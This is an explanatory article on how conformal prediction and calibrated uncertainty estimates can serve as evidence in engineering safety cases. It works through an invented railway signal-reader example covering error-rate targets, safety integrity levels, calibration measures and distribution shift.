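# Conformal prediction and calibrated uncertainty estimates as evidence in safety arguments

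## Safety cases and what an uncertainty estimate can add to them

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that turns a machine-learning model's output into a set of possible answers that contains the right answer at a rate the user chooses beforehand. It is one of several ways to obtain an uncertainty estimate, which here means any output that indicates how likely a model is to be wrong, whether a probability, a spread, an interval or a set. Such estimates matter most where a wrong answer can hurt someone. In many industries with that risk, a developer has to write a safety case, which is an argument for why the system is safe enough to use.

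### Claims, evidence and doubt

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) traces the practice to three disasters: the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, the Flixborough factory explosion of 1974 and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988. In the United Kingdom, new defence, nuclear and rail systems need a safety case before they enter service (Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, *Safety Cases*).

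The argument starts from a claim about the whole system. Engineers divide that claim into sub-claims, usually one for each hazard, and keep dividing until they can support each one with a piece of evidence, such as a test report or a design analysis. They also record the context and assumptions, because the argument is valid only while these hold. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, show why these conditions matter more for machine learning. Their example is a camera that reads road signs for a self-driving car. Nobody can list every image it might encounter, and the harm from confusing a 30 mph sign with a 60 mph one depends on where the car is.

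A safety case can also be worthless. After the loss of a Nimrod aircraft in Afghanistan in 2006, Charles Haddon-Cave reported that its safety case had missed the key dangers and was essentially a paperwork exercise. Hawkins draws on this and later critics to warn of confirmation bias, in which people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to find evidence that it is. A coverage figure backed by a theorem can easily reinforce this bias because it seems to settle the question.

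Evidence always has gaps. Test cases may not match the requirement, testers may run the wrong version of the software, and results may get corrupted before anyone analyses them. *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments* (Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues, 2011) uses the term assurance deficit for any gap in knowledge that prevents full confidence in a claim. It proposes splitting the safety case in two. The safety argument contains only what has a direct role in the chain of causes leading to a hazard. A separate confidence argument justifies trust in the safety argument by stating what supports each step, which deficits remain, and why those are tolerable. Hawkins and colleagues found that mixing the two tends to produce a long, rambling argument whose weak points are hard to see.

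Two details of their scheme matter for uncertainty estimates. First, the confidence argument has to show that each piece of evidence is trustworthy (the team ran the test properly and reported it correctly) and appropriate (the test bears on this claim, in this setting). Trustworthiness is generally easier to argue. Second, when engineers find a deficit, they can change the design, restrict how people use the system, add an independent source of evidence, or collect more evidence for the confidence argument. They will never remove every deficit, so they also have to judge when removing one would take more effort than its risk justifies.

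### An invented example: the signal reader

The signal reader and all the figures given for it are invented. A camera in the cab of a train photographs the signal ahead, and a neural network classifies the signal's aspect, which is the indication it shows. The five possible aspects, from least to most restrictive, are clear, medium, caution, low speed and stop. Their names and order come from a longer list in RailSafe's *NSG 606 Responding to signals and signs* (2018), a real rule for drivers. Under that rule, caution means that the next signal may be at stop, and medium means that the next signal shows at least a caution.

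The signal reader passes a prediction set, rather than a single answer, to a driver-assistance function. The set contains one or more aspects that might be the true one, and the function acts on the most restrictive of them. Human drivers already work in a similar way. The RailSafe rule requires them to assume the most restrictive combination that fits the remaining lights if one lamp of a colour-light signal is not visible, and to treat an unintelligible signal as stop.

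*Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Detection of Railway Signals* (Andéol, Fel and colleagues, 2023) applied conformal prediction to a related problem, locating signals in images taken from the train operator's position. The method enlarges the boxes that a detector draws around signals until they meet a chosen probability of success. The signal reader performs the next step and identifies which aspect is showing.

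One branch of its safety case might start with the top claim that trains fitted with the reader are acceptably safe on a named line, within stated limits of weather and speed. One hazard is that a train runs past a signal at stop because the driver-assistance function acted on a less restrictive reading. The sub-claim addressing that hazard is that when a signal shows stop, the reader's prediction set nearly always contains stop. The evidence for this sub-claim is a test report.

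### What the outputs look like for one image

Suppose the signal ahead shows caution, and the camera sees it through rain with a low sun behind it. The network outputs a probability for each aspect: medium 0.71, caution 0.24, clear 0.03, low speed 0.015 and stop 0.005. Its top answer is medium, a dangerous error because medium is less restrictive than caution.

The figure 0.71 is the network's chance of being right only if its probabilities are calibrated, meaning that they match observed frequencies. For example, nine in ten of the answers given 90% should be right. Networks are not calibrated by default. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (2023) warns that a classifier's output probabilities may not indicate its actual probability of being correct, and that confidence in them has to be established separately.

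An ensemble offers a second kind of output. The developers train several networks on the same task from different random starting points and compare their answers. Suppose five networks give the label "medium" probabilities of 0.93, 0.88, 0.41, 0.79 and 0.54. The average is again 0.71, but the third network ranks "caution" highest, and the wide spread suggests that the training data did not determine how to classify such an image. The spread is not a frequency, though, and a narrow spread is weak evidence that the answer is right, because all five networks can learn the same mistake from the same data.

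Conformal prediction turns the same probabilities into a set. The developers set aside a calibration set of labelled data not used in training. For each calibration image, they record the probability that the network gave to the true aspect. If they want the set to contain the true aspect 99% of the time, they find the threshold that about 99% of those probabilities reach, with a small correction for the limited number of images. If the threshold is 0.05, the set for the rainy image is {medium, caution}, because the other three aspects have probabilities below 0.05. The driver-assistance function acts on caution, which is the true aspect.

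Coverage is the rate at which prediction sets contain the true answer. The miscoverage rate is the rate at which they don't, and its target is written α, which here is 1%. A theorem guarantees the target coverage under one main condition, exchangeability, which means that calibration and operational cases could be shuffled together without changing their joint probability. This condition usually fails because of distribution shift, which is any difference between the process that produced the calibration data and the one the system meets in operation.

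The theorem requires few other assumptions. Nguyen, Barber and colleagues stress in *Preface to ‘Advancing uncertainty quantification in Artificial Intelligence systems using Conformal Prediction’* that the method needs no correct model of how the data arise and can be applied to almost any predictor. It works even for a bad network, but the sets are then larger. At the extreme, a set is vacuous, meaning that it is so large that it covers the truth but gives the system no information. For example, a signal reader that always returned all five aspects would have perfect coverage but would halt the train at every signal.

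### Three jobs for one number

An uncertainty estimate can play three roles in a safety case, and each needs a different kind of support. It can be evidence for a safety claim. It can be a safety mechanism, which is a working part of the system and needs evidence of its own. Or it can be a statement about how far to trust the rest of the argument. A developer or reviewer has to decide whether conformal sets and calibrated probabilities can fill any of these roles well enough for a safety case to rely on them.

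The estimate can serve as evidence for a sub-claim. The developers of the signal reader run it on new labelled images, count how often the prediction set contains the true aspect, and cite the result in support of the claim about signals at stop. The theorem gives them reason to expect a good count if its conditions hold, so a good count is a reason to believe that the conditions held for those images.

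The estimate's second job begins when the driver-assistance function acts on the set. The estimate then affects what the train does. On the rainy image, the train slows because the set includes "caution". *Architectural patterns for handling runtime uncertainty of data-driven models in safety-critical perception* (Groß, Adler and colleagues, 2022) describes a simple form of this for vehicles that follow one another closely. A model estimates how much grip the leading vehicle has. When the uncertainty attached to that estimate passes a fixed limit, a component called an uncertainty supervisor replaces the estimate with the worst case. The worst case is the highest grip possible, because a leader with good grip stops in a shorter distance.

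A driver-assistance function that acts on the most restrictive signal in the prediction set fails without warning when the network is confident and wrong. If the network classifies a stop signal as clear with probability 0.99, the set is {clear}, and the function has no more restrictive signal to act on. The safety argument therefore needs a separate claim that the sets widen when the network errs, supported by evidence from images that the network misclassifies.

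For the third job, the share of prediction sets with more than one signal aspect might rise from 4% to 11% over a winter. Even if no train had passed a signal wrongly, the engineers would have less reason to rely on tests they ran in summer, so the increase belongs in the confidence argument. Herd and Heinemann (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, give the number of low-confidence classifications as an example of a leading indicator, a measure that can warn of trouble before an accident happens.

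A network's confidence concerns one image, while confidence in a safety case concerns a claim about the whole system. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) points out that such claims are usually yes-or-no, so a decision-maker still has to ask how probable it is that the claim is true. Coverage of 99% does not give that probability, because it is a long-run rate for a procedure. It does not mean there is a 99% chance that the signal reader is safe, or even that this particular set is right. *Conformal Prediction = Bayes?* (2025) makes the more general point that coverage is a guarantee but does not by itself turn the output into a coherent state of belief that one can update and use for other decisions.

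Separating the roles an uncertainty estimate plays also guards against counting the same evidence three times. If a single 99% figure appears as test evidence, as the specification of the mechanism and as a reason for confidence, one bad calibration set undermines all three. Hawkins and colleagues recommend checking whether separate lines of argument share the same underlying deficit, and these three clearly would.

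### Why a theorem still leaves deficits

The proof behind conformal prediction shows that coverage holds if the data are exchangeable. It does not show that they are exchangeable, which depends on facts about rain, lenses, lamps and the people who label images. *SoK* (2026), a survey of methods for automated fact-checking, compares conformal prediction with formal verification, in which engineers prove that a specified model always behaves in a certain way. Verification gives a universal guarantee about the specified model, while conformal prediction gives a probabilistic guarantee under assumptions about the data. The survey treats neither as stronger, since each requires trusting something different.

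If the railway replaces old filament lamps with LEDs a month after the signal reader is calibrated, the reader may lose its coverage even though the proof is still valid. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* describes the general problem as an assurance gap between the failure rate that developers estimate from samples and the rate that occurs in operation. Statistical confidence closes part of this gap, but closing the rest requires an argument that the samples represent operating conditions.

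Herd and Heinemann's worked example shows that sample size captures little of the doubt about a claim. Their detector found 2,334 construction cones and missed 106, a recall of 95.66%. Their formula splits the weight of that evidence between belief in the claim, disbelief and uncertainty, and puts uncertainty at 0.0008 because the sample is large. They then added more uncertainty by hand to account for what they did not know about the quality of the data. That addition is a judgement, and it is the part a reviewer should want to discuss.

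Some deficits remain even when exchangeability holds, because the standard guarantee concerns marginal coverage, which is an average over all cases. Suppose the signal reader meets 10,000 signals, of which 400 show stop, and its prediction sets miss the true aspect 100 times. Marginal coverage is 99%, which is on target. If 60 of those misses fall on signals at stop, coverage for those signals is only 85%. Coverage within a stated kind of case is called conditional coverage, and *Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers* (2026) cautions that marginal coverage does not imply it.

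The guarantee also averages over the calibration sets that the developers might have drawn, but a train uses a threshold computed from only one. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) stresses that an unlucky draw can leave a system with poor coverage even though the theorem is true. A larger calibration set makes this less likely, which is one reason the safety case should report its size next to the coverage figure.

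The theorem is still useful as evidence because it lets a reviewer judge whether to trust the prediction sets largely by examining how the developers gathered their images, rather than by assessing millions of network weights. A railway engineer with no training in machine learning can ask which lines, months and cameras the images came from and who checked the labels, and the developers can give answers that someone else can verify.

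## Stating the claim and deriving the error rate it needs

A railway engineer can check the developers' answers only against a claim that fixes what they counted. Compare two claims about the signal reader.

Vague: the signal reader is 99% reliable and flags the cases in which it is unsure.

A precise claim would be that release 3 of the signal reader omits the true aspect from its prediction set for at most 1 signal in 2,000 on the named line, at speeds up to 120 km/h and with at least 200 metres of visibility, and that the developers have 95% confidence in that limit.

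No test could refute the vague claim, because 99% might refer to images, signals or journeys, and "reliable" might mean anything from a correct top answer to a trip without incident. *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection* gives a similar example from driving, a requirement to identify all stop signs in an urban environment in time for the vehicle to stop comfortably. Developers cannot test a network against that requirement until someone expresses it in numbers.

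### The parts of the precise claim

The component is one release of the reader, including its camera, network and threshold. If engineers retrain the network or fit a new lens, the old evidence is about a different component.

An error is a prediction set that omits the true aspect. Under this definition, the rainy image described earlier is a success because its set contains the true aspect, though it would be an error if the claim were about top answers.

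The choice of unit can change the figure by orders of magnitude. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, works through an aircraft system that warns pilots who are taxiing towards a No Entry sign. The safety assessment allows it to miss a sign in at most 0.0002 of taxi operations. The camera supplies 12 images of each sign, and the software confirms a sign if the network detects it in at least 6 of them. If the network misses each image with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of missing the sign is

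P(at least 7 misses in 12) = Σ (12 choose i) pⁱ (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, for i from 7 to 12.

With p = 0.1 this is about 0.00005, so a network that misses a tenth of all images appears to meet the limit comfortably. But successive images show nearly the same scene, and Pai concedes that their errors are not independent. If all 12 images failed together, the system would miss one sign in ten, 500 times the limit. Pai answers that the formula only sets the requirement, which testers must verify on real image sequences. That works if they measure the miss rate per sign as well as per image, so the signal reader's claim is stated per signal.

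The operating domain is the set of conditions in which the claim holds. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Lefebvre Renard, Lébé and colleagues, 2026) gives the simple example of a welding inspection system, for which experts limited image brightness, rotation to 30 degrees either way, and displacement to 5 millimetres. A claim about a rate also needs to state how often each condition occurs. Suppose the reader misses 1 signal in 10,000 in dry weather and 1 in 200 in rain. If rain affects 5% of signals, the overall rate is about 1 in 2,900, which meets the claim. If rain affects 20%, the rate is about 1 in 930, twice the limit, although every image is still inside the domain.

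The network's failure rate describes how often images that it gets wrong come up on the line. A fixed network always gives the same answer to the same image, so its errors are not random in the way a worn relay's are. Pai notes that aviation guidance avoids giving conventional software a failure rate and relies on a rigorous development process instead.

Confidence is a separate number because the developers estimate the rate from a finite test. Here, 95% confidence means that a reader with a miss rate worse than 1 in 2,000 would pass the test at most 5% of the time. Reaching that confidence takes about 6,000 test signals with no misses.

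### Deriving the target

The signal reader meets 20 signals an hour. When it gives a wrong reading, the driver fails to correct it 1 time in 1,000. A hazardous event is a wrong reading that the driver does not correct, so

hazardous events per hour = signals per hour × α × probability that the driver fails to correct.

At α = 1% this gives 20 × 0.01 × 0.001 = 0.0002, or 2 hazardous events in 10,000 hours.

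The developers then need a tolerable rate. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes setting one as a matter for dialogue between engineers, companies, regulators and the public. This example uses 1 in 100,000 per hour, a figure from the safety standard IEC 61508. Rearranging the formula gives α = 0.00001 / (20 × 0.001) = 0.0005, or 0.05%. This is the 1 signal in 2,000 in the precise claim, and it is 20 times stricter than the 1% that seemed acceptable at the start.

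Even the stricter figure, α = 0.05%, is not negligible. At that level, 100 trains each running 5,000 hours a year would have about five hazardous events a year, compared with about 100 at α = 1%.

Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, extend the same kind of calculation to injuries. In one example with illustrative figures, a car in a traffic jam meets a partly blocked lane every 50 hours, every failure to react causes a collision, and one collision in ten is fatal. A budget of one death per billion hours then allows the system to fail in 5 of every 10 million such encounters. The signal reader's formula extends only to the uncorrected reading. Its developers could add the probability that such a reading leads to a collision, which would allow a larger α, but they would need evidence for that probability too.

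### Safety integrity levels

IEC 61508, a standard for electrical and electronic safety systems, defines four safety integrity levels (SILs), each of which sets how dependable a safety function must be. According to Lundteigen's *Functional Safety* (2026), the standard uses two scales. Functions that run continuously or are needed at least once a year are measured by dangerous failures per hour. Functions needed less often are measured by the average probability that they fail when needed. The last column applies the signal reader's formula to the upper edge of each hourly band.

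| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Probability of failure when needed (rare use) | α for the signal reader with its driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 0.05% |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 0.005% |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 0.0005% |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 0.00005% |

A miscoverage rate is easy to misread as an entry in the third column, where 1% lies at the boundary between SIL 1 and SIL 2. But a function that faces one demand a year and fails 1% of the time fails about once a century, while a signal reader with α = 1% misses a signal every five hours. *Safety Argumentation for ML-Enabled Perception Systems for Autonomous Trains* (Thomas and Conrad, 2025) reports that the German project safe.trAIn considers a 1% probability of failure on demand appropriate for perception in driverless trains. The signal reader's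 developers cannot use that figure, because obstacles on the track are rare and signals are frequent.

Even at α = 0.05%, the reader alone would not be a SIL 1 function, because it would miss a signal every 100 hours, a thousand times more often than SIL 1 allows. The hazard rate falls to 1 in 100,000 an hour only because the driver corrects the reader's errors. Without the driver, α would have to be 0.00005%, or 1 signal in 2 million. A SIL also brings requirements for hardware architecture, software methods, procedures and tools, which become stricter at higher levels. Railways often use the highest levels. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues cite the Copenhagen Metro, where the interlocking, which prevents conflicting train movements, is SIL 4 and door management is SIL 3.

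### When the premises fail

The derivation counts every miss as hazardous, which is pessimistic because the driver-assistance function acts on the most restrictive aspect in the set. If a signal shows medium and the set is {caution}, the train slows unnecessarily but does not run past a signal at stop. The developers could claim credit for such harmless misses, though perhaps not much. In the earlier example, 60 of 100 misses fell on signals at stop, where every miss is hazardous. Even if the other 40 were all harmless, α could rise only to about 0.08%.

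The count also leaves out some hazards, each of which needs its own claim. If the camera never finds the signal, there is no prediction set and so no miss to record. Needless braking can cause harm too, and Thomas and Conrad list avoiding unjustified emergency braking among the typical safety goals for driverless trains.

The formula multiplies two probabilities, which is valid only if the driver's errors are independent of the camera's. Rain and low sun affect both. Suppose that in 1 of every 20 misses, the glare that caused the miss also dazzles the driver, who then fails to correct the reading 1 time in 10. The driver's average failure rate rises from 0.001 to about 0.006, which makes the hazard six times the target, so α has to fall to about 0.008% to meet the target. If every miss happened in such conditions, the hazard would be 100 times the target. Drivers may also check less carefully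 after months of correct readings, which would raise the hazard even if the camera's error rate stayed the same.

The 1 in 1,000 figure is hard to support. Tagiew and Balaji (2025), in *Measuring Train Driver Performance as Key to Approval of Driverless Trains*, found so few published measurements of how well drivers detect obstacles that they released 711 of their own from controlled experiments. Thomas and Conrad criticise a common assumption of 0.001 human errors per hour, citing work in which drivers could avoid only 30% of collisions with obstacles even in good visibility. Neither result transfers directly, because reading a signal at a known place is easier than spotting an obstacle. But the α required of the reader is inversely proportional to the driver's failure rate, so if drivers fail to correct 1 wrong reading in 100, ten times the assumed rate, α has to be ten times smaller,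 or 0.005%.

### How far models are from such targets

Alecu, Bonnin and colleagues compared safety objectives with model performance in one railway case and one automotive case (*Can we reconcile safety objectives with machine learning performances?*, 2022). In both, the models fell far short of the objectives. Conformal prediction was one of several remedies the researchers examined, along with monitoring, combining different models, letting a classifier reject an input, and using repeated readings over time.

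Later comparisons find the same gap. *Perspectives on AI-ML Safety Assurance* (Ledinot, Quere and colleagues, 2024) puts the best machine learning can do at roughly 1 error in 1,000 outputs and the minimum requirement at 1 in 100,000. In September 2026, Lefebvre Renard and colleagues, all at the train manufacturer Alstom, wrote that models typically aim for 80% to 99% accuracy, which falls short of SIL rates, and that railways do not currently use AI in safety-critical functions. Accuracy is measured per answer and SIL rates per hour, so the comparison depends on how often the model has to answer. At 20 signals an hour, 99% accuracy means an error every five hours, which is 20,000 times the upper limit for SIL 1.

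Conformal prediction changes this comparison because a prediction set can contain the correct answer more often than the network's top answer is right. A network with 99% accuracy can reach 99.95% coverage, but only with larger sets, and more of those sets will slow the train.

Researchers disagree about whether system design can close the rest of the gap. Thomas and Conrad expect a single machine-learning component to reach only a low level of integrity, and look to measures such as a conventional checker or several dissimilar models that vote. Werling and colleagues illustrate the benefit of voting with three sensors that miss 0, 1 and 2 of 1,000 pedestrians. If the car brakes when at least two sensors detect a pedestrian, the predicted failure probability is about 1 in 90,000. Showing this by testing the whole system would take about 100 times as much data. Their framework supported the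 regulatory approval of BMW's first system that lets drivers take their eyes off the road. Ledinot and colleagues argue that fault-tolerant design and rigorous development together will still not be enough.

The argument depends mainly on the voting calculation's assumption that camera, radar and lidar fail independently. This is plausible for sensors that work on different physical principles, but much less so for several networks that share one camera. BMW's approval shows that regulators will accept an argument of this kind for a narrow domain, motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. It is weak evidence that they would accept one for reading railway signals with a single camera.

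### Where 90% or 95% coverage is still useful

At 95% coverage the signal reader would miss one signal an hour, and at 90% it would miss two. Even with the driver's corrections, the hazard rate would be 100 or 200 times the target. Coverage at these levels can still support a weaker claim.

One case is an advisory reader, which displays its set to the driver but never controls the train. Suppose a driver working alone misread 1 signal in 1,000, or one every 50 hours. If the driver heeded every warning, and the driver's errors and the reader's were independent, 95% coverage would leave one uncorrected misreading every 1,000 hours. The developers could then claim a twentyfold improvement on the driver alone, without claiming that the reader makes the train safe. Pai's aircraft system has a similar role. Pilots are the main barrier, so the safety assessment rates a failed alert as minor and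 allows one per 1,000 flight hours. The argument is weakest when the set omits the correct reading and contains the driver's mistaken one, because the driver will take the set as confirmation.

Modest coverage can also be enough for one of several independent barriers. If three independent sources each gave a set with 95% coverage, and the function acted on the most restrictive aspect in any of them, all three sets would omit the true aspect for only 0.05³ of signals, or 0.0125%, which is within the 0.05% target. But if a dirty lamp or low sun made all three fail together on 1 signal in 500, the miss rate would be at least 0.2%, however good each source was otherwise.

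The least demanding use of prediction sets is to choose which images people review first. Suppose engineers have 10,000 recorded signals to label, and 1,500 of the prediction sets contain more than one aspect. They can start with those 1,500 images. At 95% coverage, about 500 sets will omit the true aspect, and that review will miss any of these that contain a single aspect. This is acceptable for finding difficult images to study, but not for labelling a calibration set, because the errors would affect the threshold on which the safety claim depends.

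## Choosing between ensembles, Bayesian approximations and conformal prediction

The signal reader's target is fixed at 1 missed signal in 2,000, and its developers now have to choose a method for turning the network's output into an uncertainty estimate. Similar-looking numbers from different methods mean different things. A figure of 95% may be a network's own score, an average over several networks, an upper bound from a statistical test, or a long-run rate for a procedure. An assessor needs to know which of these the safety case uses and what assumptions the figure depends on.

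### What calibration means and how to measure it

Let ŷ be the network's top answer, y the true answer and p̂ the probability the network gives to ŷ, known as its confidence. The network is calibrated if

P(ŷ = y | p̂ = p) = p, for every p between 0 and 1.

This covers only the top answers. The signal reader's set also depends on the probabilities of the other aspects. For example, on the rainy image, the set included caution, to which the network gave a probability of 0.24. The developers therefore need the stricter property that P(y = k | p̂ₖ = p) = p for each aspect k, where p̂ₖ is the probability the network gives to that aspect.

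Few images share exactly the same confidence, so testers sort N test answers into bins B₁ to B_S by confidence. In each bin they compare the share of right answers, acc, with the average confidence, conf. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the size of the bins:

ECE = Σ (|Bₛ| / N) × |acc(Bₛ) − conf(Bₛ)|, for s from 1 to S.

Suppose the developers test the signal reader on 1,000 images and use two bins.

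| Average confidence | Images | Right overall | Right in dry weather | Right in rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 800 | 760 (95%) | 594 of 600 (99%) | 166 of 200 (83%) |
| 0.70 | 200 | 136 (68%) | 80 of 100 (80%) | 56 of 100 (56%) |

The ECE is 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.02 = 0.004, or 0.4%. It is this low because, in both bins, the network is underconfident in dry weather and overconfident in rain, and the two errors nearly cancel. On the 300 rainy images alone, the ECE is 12.7%.

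Bin size matters too. If a bin holds only 100 images and the network is perfectly calibrated at 0.9, chance alone typically produces a gap of about 2 percentage points between confidence and accuracy. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) call this sensitivity to small test sets a major limitation of ECE.

A model can also be perfectly calibrated but useless. Suppose 60% of the signals on the line show clear, 15% medium, 15% caution, 6% low speed and 4% stop, and a model reports exactly these probabilities for every image without looking at it. It always predicts clear with confidence 0.6 and is right 60% of the time, so its ECE is zero. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, give this as the reason not to rely on ECE alone. A prediction set built from such a model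 would need all five aspects to reach 99.95% coverage, since leaving out stop, the rarest, would reduce coverage to 96%.

The Brier score does separate this model from a good one. For each image it adds up the squared differences between the stated probabilities and the truth, which is 1 for the true aspect and 0 for the others. The base-rate model averages 0.59 and a perfect model scores 0. But Ovadia and colleagues note that the score is insensitive to the probabilities of rare events, and stop is rare on this line. An assessor should ask for both measures, broken down by weather and by aspect. Even then, neither measure can replace the miss rate, because the target of 0.05% is one-eighth of the reassuring ECE in the table.

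### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling is the simplest way to fix a badly calibrated network. The developers divide the network's raw scores z by a constant T before turning them into probabilities, p̂ = softmax(z / T), and choose the T that makes the true labels of some held-out images most probable. A T above 1 flattens the probabilities. With T = 2, the rainy image's probability for medium falls from 0.71 to 0.50, caution rises from 0.24 to 0.29, and clear, low speed and stop rise to 0.10, 0.07 and 0.04. Temperature scaling never changes the order of the aspects, so it can't correct a wrong top answer.

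Rescaling also changes the prediction set. With the old threshold of 0.05, the set would now include clear and low speed, so the developers have to compute a new threshold whenever they change T.

The temperature-scaled probabilities match observed frequencies only if a single T suits every image and the held-out images resemble those on the line. In the table above, the rainy images need a T above 1 and the dry ones a T below 1, so any single value will leave at least one group miscalibrated. Evidence for temperature scaling should therefore come from a third set of images, used neither to train the network nor to fit T, with results reported for each weather condition.

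### Deep ensembles

A deep ensemble, like the five networks that read the rainy image earlier, averages its members' probabilities when it classifies. For a numerical quantity, each member usually outputs a mean and a variance, and the ensemble's variance is

average of the members' variances + variance of the members' means.

The first term estimates aleatoric uncertainty, which is noise in the data that more training images would not remove, such as glare that hides a lamp. The second term estimates epistemic uncertainty, which is what the networks have failed to learn from limited data.

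An ensemble takes several times the computing of a single network, though the increase need not be very large. Ovadia and colleagues found that five networks gave most of the benefit they saw with up to 50. Doubling the width of a single network's layers gave no such benefit, so size alone does not explain the gain.

The spread of an ensemble's predictions measures ignorance only if the members disagree wherever the data leave the answer open, and nothing in the training forces them to. Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026) point out in *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* that members can either diverge or agree beyond the data, so their disagreement signals a new situation only when they happen to extrapolate differently.

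The members can also learn the same mistake from their shared training data. Suppose the contractor who labelled the images from one junction recorded every low-speed signal there as medium. All five networks would output medium at 0.97 or above, with almost no spread. If the same contractor labelled the test images, those wrong readings would count as correct in the test.

An assessor should therefore ask how often all the ensemble's members are wrong at once on images that someone else labelled. If each of five networks misread 1% of images and their errors were independent, all five would fail on 1 image in 10 billion. The measured rate might well be 1 in 250, which is eight times the signal reader's whole error budget.

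### Monte Carlo dropout and other approximate posteriors

Bayesian methods start from a prior, which is a probability distribution over the network's weights θ before anyone has seen data. The likelihood says how probable the data D are for given weights. Combining them gives the posterior, and a prediction averages over it:

p(θ | D) ∝ p(D | θ) × p(θ), and p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, θ) p(θ | D) dθ.

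The result follows from the prior and the likelihood by probability theory, but both are choices, and in the following example they change the estimate from the same test by a factor of about 90. Suppose the signal reader misses nothing in 100 foggy test images. With a prior that treats every miss rate as equally likely, the posterior average miss rate is 1/102, or about 1%. With a prior centred on 0.1%, equivalent to a long record of earlier success, it is 1/1,100, or 0.09%. If the 100 images show only ten signals, ten times each, and the likelihood counts signals rather than images, it is 1/12, or about 8%, even with the first prior.

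A prior over the millions of weights in a network is harder to defend than one about a miss rate, because nobody has experience of what the weights ought to be. The benchmark by Lawal and colleagues shows the consequence for Gaussian processes, a Bayesian method that puts the prior directly on functions through a kernel, a rule for how closely the outputs for nearby inputs should agree. On data from a ship's gas turbine, at speeds above any in training, one kernel gave intervals that covered every true value but were twice as wide as the full range of the quantity. A kernel chosen for its performance on the training conditions cut coverage to 80%. On building heating data, choosing the kernel the same way raised coverage from 8% to 48%. The developers could not tell from data inside the training range which prior would work outside it.

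The exact posterior of a large network also cannot be computed in practice, so developers approximate it. Monte Carlo dropout takes the least computation. Dropout switches off a random fraction of a network's units during training. If developers leave it on in operation and run the same image through 100 times, for example, they get 100 slightly different answers and use their spread as the uncertainty. That spread depends on the fraction of units switched off, which the developers choose. In *Neural Networks based Conformal Prediction for Pipeline Structural Response*, El Mekkaoui, Ferreira and colleagues (2023) tried fractions from 0.1 to 0.5 on a model of undersea pipelines hooked by a ship's anchor. Accuracy hardly differed, but only 0.4 and 0.5 gave well-calibrated uncertainty.

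*Conformal Fusion Under Missing Modalities* (2026) reports that dropout underestimates epistemic uncertainty and that researchers now generally prefer ensembles or Laplace approximations. A Laplace approximation replaces the posterior with a Gaussian centred on the trained weights, often for the last layer only. The same paper cites work in which this performed nearly as well as ensembles with negligible extra computation. The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) attributes the weakness of dropout to correlation between its sub-networks, which all come from one trained network.

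When a safety case cites "Bayesian uncertainty", reviewers should ask for a sensitivity analysis. The developers can repeat the calculation with other reasonable priors, dropout rates and noise models, and report how much the answer changes. They should also compare the stated probabilities with outcomes on held-out data, as they would for a non-Bayesian method.

### How the methods hold up under distribution shift

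In 2019 Ovadia and colleagues ran the first large comparison of uncertainty methods under distribution shift. They tested image classifiers on images distorted in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five strengths each. All the methods had low ECE on mildly distorted images. As the distortion grew, the ECE of temperature scaling rose sharply, while ensembles performed best. In one experiment, most methods were confidently wrong on images of a completely different kind from the training data.

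Artificial image distortions may not resemble the changes that occur in real use, so Roschewitz and colleagues used real changes of hospital scanner, staining procedure, location and population. They trained 420 models across eight tasks. Ensembles of three models were better calibrated than single models, both on familiar data and under shift, and models that started from a large pretrained network did better than models trained from scratch. Applying temperature scaling to each member before averaging gave lower calibration error under shift, while applying it after averaging was usually better on familiar data. For single models, adding a few unrelated pictures of textures to the calibration images improved calibration under shift but often worsened it on familiar data.

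*Beyond Accuracy* (August 2026) found less encouraging results when it tested large models for satellite images under increasing cloud. Temperature scaling left the calibration error under cloud essentially unchanged because it had been fitted once, on clear images, and ensembles removed only part of the error. A Gaussian-process output layer roughly halved the overconfidence under heavy cloud, but its error on clear images was three times as high, at 0.108 against 0.036.

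The October 2026 benchmark by Lawal and colleagues covers numerical predictions on seven engineering datasets, with a 95% coverage target for each method. Under moderate shift, the new conditions still overlapped the training conditions, while under severe shift they were mostly outside the training range, such as a summer hotter than any on record, or involved a new kind of fault or season.

| Method | Familiar conditions | Moderate shift | Severe shift |
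|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 96% | 91% | 60% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 96% | 93% | 65% |
| Bayesian neural network | 96% | 90% | 54% |
| Gaussian process | 93% | 87% | 70% |
| Basic conformal prediction | 96% | 89% | 48% |

The collapse of the ensembles is consistent with the finding that they are among the best options. In most of the datasets, the ensemble's spread grew with its error even under severe shift, but not by enough. An ensemble's spread can be better for ranking images by risk than for estimating how large the risk is, so it is reasonable to use as a warning but a poor basis for a number in a safety claim.

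The signal reader's developers therefore need test images from a new camera or a first winter, or they have to exclude those conditions from the operating domain.

### Uncertainty wrappers

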